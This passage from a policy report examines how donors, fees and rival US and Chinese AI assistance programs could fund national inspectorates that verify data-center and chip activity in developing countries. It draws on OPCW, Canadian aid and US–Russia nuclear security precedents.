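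The evaluation found strong evidence that participants gained knowledge, skills and equipment, and further evidence that they used them. Whether the program had improved countries' compliance with treaties was less certain, because the cause of any improvement was hard to identify. There was "limited documented evidence" of outcomes in general, because older projects hadn't been required to report them and most newer ones hadn't run long enough. Where documents were missing, the evaluators relied on interviews. Canada's database also recorded more than half the projects by region rather than by country, so the evaluators couldn't work out the program's effect on each country.

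The most convincing example is from Ghana, where Canada had supported three laboratories that tested for animal diseases. When COVID-19 overwhelmed the country's one laboratory for testing people, the three were able to help. The pandemic tested the laboratories' abilities directly, which a course questionnaire can't do.

The evaluators linked lasting results to local ownership, political commitment, a thorough needs assessment, practical training followed by coaching, and several years of funding. They also recommended planning for equipment maintenance. Projects tended to struggle when leaders only pretended to support them, when trainees were too senior or about to change jobs, or when designers copied a project from another country. The advice is sensible, but the evaluators didn't compare similar projects with and without each feature, so it is hard to tell which matter most.

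The evaluation also shows that donors' priorities affect who gets help. Canada's new projects usually grew out of existing relationships or contacts made at conferences, so governments that rarely attend may be left out. Its spending jumped from C$66 million to C$167 million in the first year of the pandemic. Meanwhile, its support for a UN resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups fell below C$1 million a year. A country that relied on that support could have lost it without doing anything wrong.

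### When the money stops

Russia is the best-documented case of a state taking over verification-related costs from a donor. Starting in 1993, the United States spent more than $1 billion to improve security at dozens of Russian sites that held nuclear material. Most of the cooperation ended in December 2014, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened next.

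The Americans had planned a gradual handover. US law originally required Russia to take full responsibility for the new security systems by January 1, 2013. In 2010 GAO judged this unlikely, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018. Russia ended most of the cooperation three years before the new deadline, in response to American sanctions over Ukraine.

The sites had been getting better at looking after their systems. American teams rated 25 of them on seven abilities, such as training staff, maintaining equipment and calculating running costs. The number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last ones, which were mostly from 2012 to 2014. But one site still lacked several kilometers of modern fencing and sensors, another lost a planned $300,000 software upgrade, and some of the cameras the United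 States had supplied early on were already obsolete.

Russia appears to have since paid for security at the sites, but people GAO interviewed doubted it spent enough to replace the American money. Independent experts thought the sites had probably kept up their defenses against outsiders, but weren't protecting the material well enough against their own employees. The United States had also depended on the program for information, and nobody in Washington could check these views because American staff lost access to the sites when the projects ended.

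Russia had a large nuclear industry and its own experts, so a state with one AI cluster specialist might cope much worse. But running a nine-person AI authority would cost far less than guarding 25 nuclear sites. More generally, a handover date gives little protection if the relationship breaks down first. A host state should check every year what it could still do if the donor left the next day.

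Donors can leave abruptly too. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by July it had closed the aid agency USAID and canceled most of its projects. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, and announced that it would leave 66 other international bodies. One of them, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, helps coordinate training for governments with weak cybersecurity. Many recipients lost their funding because American policy had changed, whether or not their projects were working.

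The United States was still an active member of the OPCW in March 2026, when it cast the only vote against adjusting the Director-General's salary, with forty members in favor. Its vote looks more like an objection to costs than preparation for leaving. The Director-General was also worried about money, and told the council that many governments faced "severe fiscal constraints" while some people increasingly doubted that international organizations could do their jobs.

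### Does aid displace domestic effort?

Critics argue that governments substitute aid for their own spending. If a donor offers to pay nine inspectors $100,000 each, the finance minister can spend the $900,000 on something else. Some evidence for this comes from health care. In *The Lancet* in 2010, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of health aid to governments was associated with a fall of between $0.43 and $1.14 in the governments' own health spending.

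The criticism seems especially strong for AI, because a country with large data centers can usually afford a few inspectors. If donors provided them for free, ministers could avoid arguing with the industry about who should pay, but that argument may be necessary to build political support for the authority.

Defenders of aid can reply that it can't displace spending that would never have happened. The host state bears the cost of verification, while much of the benefit goes to other countries, so it would probably spend too little on its own. The health evidence is also disputed. When Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid re-examined it in 2012, the apparent displacement was no longer significant after they removed outliers. Help can also lead the recipient to do more, as Saudi Arabia's move from recipient to donor in COMPASS suggests.

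Whether aid displaces a host government's own spending may depend on the kind of help. Aid that covers the salaries of clerks and customs officers can easily displace it, because most host states could already pay them. Providing time with someone who has run a large AI cluster is less likely to do so, since a government may be unable to hire such a person at any salary its rules allow. Donors should therefore concentrate on scarce expertise and shared tools, and expect all but the poorest hosts to pay ordinary salaries from the start.

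### Making help more reliable

Compulsory dues provide steadier funding than gifts. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database describes the country's OPCW dues as a legally binding obligation and non-discretionary spending, so officials don't have to defend them against other projects every year. The OPCW's members have called for all its core programs to move gradually into the regular budget. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) is more cautious and forecasts that gifts will remain "a valuable supplement".

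But members don't always pay their dues within the required 30 days of receiving the bill. Late payments in 2025 forced the OPCW to take €3.0 million from its reserves, and it narrowly avoided taking more. Thirty-two members were in arrears. Dues that arrive after the end of the year can't fund that year's courses, and the OPCW has sometimes moved unspent assistance money elsewhere.

Governments can also erode an agency's funding slowly by not raising dues with inflation. Around 2021, the OPCW was keeping members' dues flat, with no increase for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. At 3% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its purchasing power. An AI inspectorate's budget would need to rise at least as fast as inflation, and probably faster, since the number of data centers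 is growing.

Having several donors reduces the power each one has over a fund. If six donors pay equal shares and one leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas a fund with one donor would lose all of it. But the fund should set its own priorities, because six donors who each choose a favorite project can leave gaps or pay for the same thing twice. Even a single donor can duplicate its own work. GAO found that a US Defense Department program was planning nuclear security training in two countries where an Energy Department agency was already doing something similar.

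Finding six donors may be difficult. Organizations told the Canadian evaluators that a system for matching weapons projects with donors mostly directed them back to Canada, the United States and Britain. Donors may also cut their budgets at the same time, as Britain and the United States did in 2025. The fund would need about a year's spending in reserve to protect hosts from such cuts.

Open-source tools would let a host state keep using its register and analysis software after a donor left. Its engineers could also read the code and correct a bad assumption about power use. Someone would still have to update the software for new chips. Cheats could also study the code, so the authority should keep its choice of samples secret. The host would still need a separate right to data that belongs to someone else, such as a manufacturer's sales records, preferably under the agreement itself.

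Training local trainers works best where there are enough students to keep them busy. Canada helped Thailand's nuclear regulator develop a national training center between 2020 and 2023, then funded the center to train people and develop trainers across Southeast Asia. A nine-person AI authority wouldn't need a trainer of its own, so a regional center makes more sense. That center should train several instructors for each subject, because data centers will try to hire the good ones.

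Cost-sharing can make a handover gradual. Suppose an authority costs $1.5 million a year and the donor pays 80% in the first year, 60% in the second, and so on down to nothing in the fifth. The host's share would start at $300,000 and rise by that amount each year, and the donor would spend $3 million in total. This schedule is easier to write into a contract than to enforce. If the host misses its payment in the third year, the donor can stop paying and let verification collapse, or cover the gap and show the host that it can miss payments without consequence.

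A better penalty would be to return the host to an earlier stage of supervision. The inspectorate would take over part of the checking and bill the host for it.

### A fee on data centers

Suppose a host state has 500 MW of large data centers and charges the owners $4,000 per megawatt a year:

500 MW × $4,000 = $2 million

This would pay for 20 staff at $100,000 each. If a third of the money went on travel, equipment and offices, it would still pay for 13, more than the nine the team needs. The owners' annual fee would be about 0.013% of the cost of building the data centers.

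The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for making the party responsible for a problem pay while a separate body, the OPCW, does the checking. Members with chemical weapons or former weapons factories repay the OPCW for some of the cost of checking them, and it expected these repayments to total about €248,000 in 2026. Japan also has to pay for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. By the end of January 2026, it had reported destroying 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, and the OPCW had verified this. The payers are governments, though, and some are behind with their payments.

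A company can put more pressure on a small national office than a government usually can on the OPCW. If the 500 MW included a campus the size of DayOne's 473 MW site in Johor, one owner would provide almost 95% of the authority's income. An order to shut down that owner's chips permanently would end those payments, and nearly all the inspectors would lose their jobs. With five owners of equal size, losing one would still eliminate four jobs.

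The authority would also gain from the industry's growth. Fees from another 250 MW would pay for ten more posts, so its managers might hesitate to say that the country was building data centers faster than anyone could inspect them. A fee based on declared capacity would also give owners a small reason to under-report, making information the authority needs less accurate. Basing the fee on the electricity company's figures would be safer.

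The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the budget and the fees go to the Treasury, so inspectors depend less on the companies that pay for them. A host state could similarly fix the authority's budget for three years and divide the bill among the owners by size. If one site closed, the owners of the others would pay more and the inspectors would keep their jobs. The law would have to guarantee that budget.

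The authority needs its first staff while the data center is under construction, before any fees come in. A donor could lend the authority the first two years' salaries and recover the money from later fees. Alternatively, the state could charge owners when they apply to build, which would also discourage companies from reserving electricity for data centers they never intend to finish.

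## Rival United States and Chinese offers of AI help to developing states

The United States and China both offer AI to developing countries, but hardly any of it would help a government check what the data centers on its territory are doing. The American program promotes sales by American companies. China offers training places, free models and membership in a new organization in Shanghai. Many states choose from both offers. This competition could help verification if the two powers backed one set of tests for inspectors. It would do harm if each trained its own inspectors, or won customers by asking them fewer questions.

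### The American program

According to the law firm Baker Botts, the US Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 to carry out an order President Trump issued in July. Companies apply as consortia, each of which must offer a full package of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials then recommend the approved packages to foreign buyers.

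The department received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, three times as many as it had expected, and officials warned that they had too few staff for the work (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November it chose the first 33 consortia. It also renamed the program American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Nineteen companies lead the consortia, including Microsoft and IBM (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026).

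Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses, and referrals to federal lenders. The program doesn't guarantee funding, a license or a sale. By mid-November, it had produced a list of sellers, and any data centers would come later. A second route, for single deals that don't need the full package, opened on November 30.

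Consortia may include training for the buyer's workforce, but they don't have to. Nothing in the call asks them to train a regulator.

The United States has also made smaller offers. In February 2026 the Peace Corps announced a Tech Corps, whose volunteers would help other countries use American AI. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and expanded it in June (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In August the department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

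Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the US program could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If they are right, a poor country that American companies ignored before 2025 will probably still interest few of them.

### China's offer

China began with a capacity-building plan in September 2024 and added a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, which covers infrastructure, open models, safety and help for developing countries. It made its largest promises a year later. In a speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) adds that China will set up AI application centers with six regional groups, including ASEAN and the African Union,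 and give 30 countries access to MAZU, a weather-warning system. The ministry's account gives no cost for these commitments.

If the roughly 130 countries that count themselves as developing shared the five thousand places equally, each would get about eight a year.

Some of the help has arrived. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai that warmly supports China's approach, describes an October 2025 workshop where 38 people from 21 countries studied governance, ethics and industrial uses of AI, and visited companies. MAZU was running in seven countries by April 2026. Laos has a national language model, developed through a joint center with China, and a Ugandan team adapted a free Chinese model to 31 local languages.

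Chinese companies also sell services, as American ones do. Alibaba has opened a second data center in Dubai, and Tencent has announced an investment of more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia. Huawei's technology runs a government and banking cloud in Cambodia. Yao counts these as international public goods alongside the weather warnings, but most are ordinary commercial activity.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious part of the offer. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, among them Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Oman. A council will make decisions, which a secretariat will carry out. WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, through exchanges,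 training and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI services with suppliers and support the United Nations' work on AI.

WAICO does not yet provide help. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 members to ratify it.

### How much of this is about verification?

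| Kind of help | United States | China | Value for checking AI activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Packages for sale from 33 consortia, with possible referrals to lenders | Data centers and cloud services from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent | None by itself, and it gives the host more to check |
| Models | Part of every full package | Free models that local teams can adapt | Could help officials compare records |
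| Skills for using AI | Optional part of a package; Tech Corps volunteers | 5,000 training places; company courses | Small |
| Regulation | Cybersecurity standards built into packages | Governance seminars; a planned safety network with ASEAN | Some, mostly for judging models |
| Verification | None in the published terms | None in the published terms | None |

The planned China-ASEAN AI Safety Network comes closest to offering help with verification. Ministers have agreed to promote its launch, and it would cover safety tests of algorithms, warnings about risky models, detection of deepfakes and emergency response. Officials could usefully learn to test a chatbot for dangerous behavior, but they still wouldn't know how to count chips or read a cluster's usage logs.

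The cybersecurity part of an American package may produce useful records as a side effect. A well-run data center logs who used which machines in order to catch intruders. A host state could require, as a condition of purchase, that the operator keep those logs for five years and show them to officials. Applicants to the program must also tell the US government who they expect to use their equipment, as far as they know, and the host could ask for a copy.

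Redirecting even a little of the existing help would make a difference. If China used 2% of its 5,000 training places for verification, the 100 officials trained could staff eleven nine-person authorities. But neither government has proposed a curriculum, and each would want to know what the other was teaching.

### The conditions

The American call for proposals bars companies based in or controlled by "countries of concern", which include China, from being members, subcontractors or local partners. American packages can't use a Chinese model, even a free one. The department also looks for hardware that is at least 51% American by value. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's country can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for that country's market.

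These rules bind the consortium, so a Malaysian ministry could buy an American package for one building and use Huawei chips in another. But a Malaysian contractor with a Chinese majority owner couldn't install the American servers. The chip export rules also apply, including the November 2026 license requirement for five countries and the limits on Chinese remote customers.

China publishes fewer conditions with its help, but in October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI technology. If China adopts them, a host state that uses both countries' equipment could need American permission to upgrade one data center and Chinese permission to upgrade another. A dispute between the two powers could interrupt both upgrades.

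A mix of American and Chinese chips also makes verification harder. Suppose a country has 20,000 Nvidia H100s and 30,000 Chinese chips that are each half as fast. Its total is equivalent to 35,000 H100s, but an official who treated every chip as an H100 would report 50,000, or 43% too many. To avoid this error, the inspectorate would need to measure both kinds of chip itself and publish a conversion table. The host would also need sales records from American and Chinese manufacturers to check its first inventory, and both governments may be reluctant to let their companies share them.

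Operators may have a reason to hide Chinese chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export rules. A Malaysian company that declares Ascend chips to its national authority might worry that the United States will find out and cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. The agreement could forbid governments to use declarations to enforce their own export controls. The United States would probably resist this, but without some such protection operators will be less honest in their declarations.

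### The case each side makes

American officials argue that a country should be able to trust the systems its government, banks and hospitals run on. They say that buying from an adversary leaves it exposed, and that the export program offers a secure alternative that American companies can deliver at scale. William Kimmitt, who runs trade promotion at the Commerce Department, wants the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration). Officials also say openly that the program is meant to support American jobs, and David Fogel, a Commerce official, called the competition with China "a race America has to win" (IANS).

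Xi argued that AI will make some countries much richer, while those without chips, data or trained people could fall further behind, which he called a new "historical injustice". China therefore says it wants to share models and training, and to give developing countries a say in the rules. Xi also objected to governments applying the concept of national security too broadly to AI. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the Chinese view that American export controls are an attempt to preserve technological dominance.

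The United States and China each promise to free countries from dependence on the other. China's claim is stronger where it gives models away, because a state that has downloaded a model can keep using it if relations with China break down. Cloud services don't offer that advantage, since a Cambodian bank on a Huawei system would have as much trouble replacing its supplier as a bank that relied on Microsoft. American hardware has a different advantage in that it remains in demand, including in China.

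Neither the American nor the Chinese offer would give a host state an impartial check on large training runs, and neither government says much about who should do the checking. Xi called for "technological monitoring" and early warning to keep AI under human control, but he also stressed consensus between countries, and WAICO's published aims don't include inspections. American policy relies on export licenses, which serve American security first.

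### What recipients do with the competition

Malaysia has accepted help from both China and the United States. It founded WAICO with China and four months later told its data centers to follow American chip rules. Yao reports that the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI services on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's free models, while the large sites in Johor depend on Nvidia chips. Working with both countries keeps more suppliers and customers available to Malaysia, and lets it turn to one if the other's terms become too strict.

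The UAE has aligned itself more closely with the United States and gained more from it. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The country joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and gained license-free access to chips that July. It has not joined WAICO, but a university in Abu Dhabi helped build a reasoning model on Alibaba's free Qwen model, and Alibaba runs data centers in Dubai. The US government is evidently more concerned about who can access the chips than about whose software a university uses.

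Kenya has less to bargain with. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment there in 2024, including a data center that would run on geothermal power, and Kenya became a founding member of WAICO two years later. Membership requires little of Kenya and may bring places on training courses. Kenya seems less likely to insist that either side pay for a chip inspector, because both could build a data center elsewhere.

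The four most likely candidates for help with verification are Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and the UAE. All but the UAE have joined WAICO, and the same three need American licenses for advanced chips. Singapore and Thailand are on the same license list but don't appear among WAICO's members, so the risk of Chinese companies renting chips in these countries is a better explanation for the license requirement than punishment for joining WAICO.

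Recipients could use the rivalry to bargain for help with verification, and a few could probably get it. An American consortium that wants to sell a $3 billion data center would be unlikely to give up the deal to avoid paying $300,000 a year for specialist inspectors, and a Chinese company would have the same incentive. But so far recipient governments have mostly asked for investment, chips and models in their own languages.

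### The United Nations alternative

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on capacity-building. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. The resolutions are not binding and do not set up inspections, but they show the two governments can agree that poorer countries need help.

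In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. By then the United States no longer supported this work. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses research, so it could help governments agree on which verification methods work, but it has no authority to enter data centers.

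Funding is the weak point. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a global AI fund in 2024, along with a network of training centers. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a fundraising target of $3 billion for the fund. At the cost estimates used for data centers, that would pay for a single 100 MW site. Ten national authorities, at $1.5 million a year each, could run for two years on $30 million, or 1% of the target. The fund would achieve little by trying to give every poor country its own AI chips, but it could pay for trained officials in every host state likely to need them.

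Training networks are also beginning to form. Members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network met in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. If most of the teaching and funding comes from China, American officials may treat the network as Chinese whatever its formal status.

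The same could happen to WAICO. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, although its founding agreement refers to the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and WAICO says it is open to any state. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, asks whether this openness will lead to real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards by default.

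### Would rivalry help or harm verification?

Competition between the United States and China attracts resources for verification that would not otherwise be available. An official in Washington or Beijing may struggle to justify paying for chip inspectors in Jakarta on grounds of world safety, but find it easier once the other side has offered help. The recipient could also have each side's experts check the other's work. If an American-trained team and a Chinese-trained team each found 70% of planted errors, and the errors they missed were independent, together they would find 91%.

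Using two teams also produces more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags 5% of honest records, the two together will flag nearly 10%, and the host's officials will have to settle nearly twice as many disputes. The teams may also be biased. If American-trained inspectors tend to trust American operators and Chinese-trained inspectors tend to trust Chinese ones, having two teams helps only when both visit every site. The worst arrangement would be for each power's trainees to inspect the sites of its own companies, though the companies would probably prefer it.

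Separate American and Chinese standards could do more lasting damage. WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, according to RCC, and the American program favors packages that follow American cybersecurity standards. Most differences between the two sets of standards would be harmless, but if one group of states reports computing power in the units of the American export rules and another uses a Chinese measure, analysts could not easily add up a customer's computing use across countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Each power could then accept reports from friendly states and dismiss the rest as unreliable.

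The greatest danger is that suppliers compete by being lenient. If American companies require a host to register every large customer and Chinese companies don't, a government that dislikes the paperwork can choose the Chinese offer. American companies will then ask Washington to relax its rules. If Beijing adopts strict controls, Chinese companies could press it to do the same. A host state can't fix this alone, because a neighbor may accept the data center on easier terms.

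The two powers could prevent it with a short list of conditions for any large shipment of chips: serial numbers for the host's register, a named operator, and the host's right to enter the building. Both would have to apply the list to their own companies. They agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)), and could discuss the list there. Accepting it would be a much smaller concession than accepting a limit on training runs, and each would gain some assurance about chips the other had sold.

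### What the OPCW shows about sharing the work

Both powers help to train officials under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American experts taught at the first course in Jinja, the United States mentored Guatemala, and Shanghai hosted the OPCW's first training on AI. Together the two countries owe about two-fifths of the OPCW's dues. A Ugandan customs officer learns the same list of chemicals and the same forms whichever country provides the training. Laboratories in both countries take the same tests and face the same penalty for reporting a chemical that isn't there.

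Shared training hasn't kept politics out of the OPCW. In 2018, over the objections of Russia and China, its members gave it the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The argument continued for years, but it was about who should assign blame. Nobody responded by setting up a second list of chemicals or a rival network of laboratories, so routine declarations and inspections could continue.

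The Convention's rules existed before most of the officials who apply them took a course. An AI inspectorate would have a harder start, because China's 5,000 trainees will finish by about 2031 and American packages may be running in dozens of countries before there is any treaty to teach. By then each group of officials could have its own forms, software and habits, and governments that had paid for them would be reluctant to switch. The United States and China could avoid much of this by agreeing now on a unit for computing power and a standard chip inventory, even before they agree on any limits.
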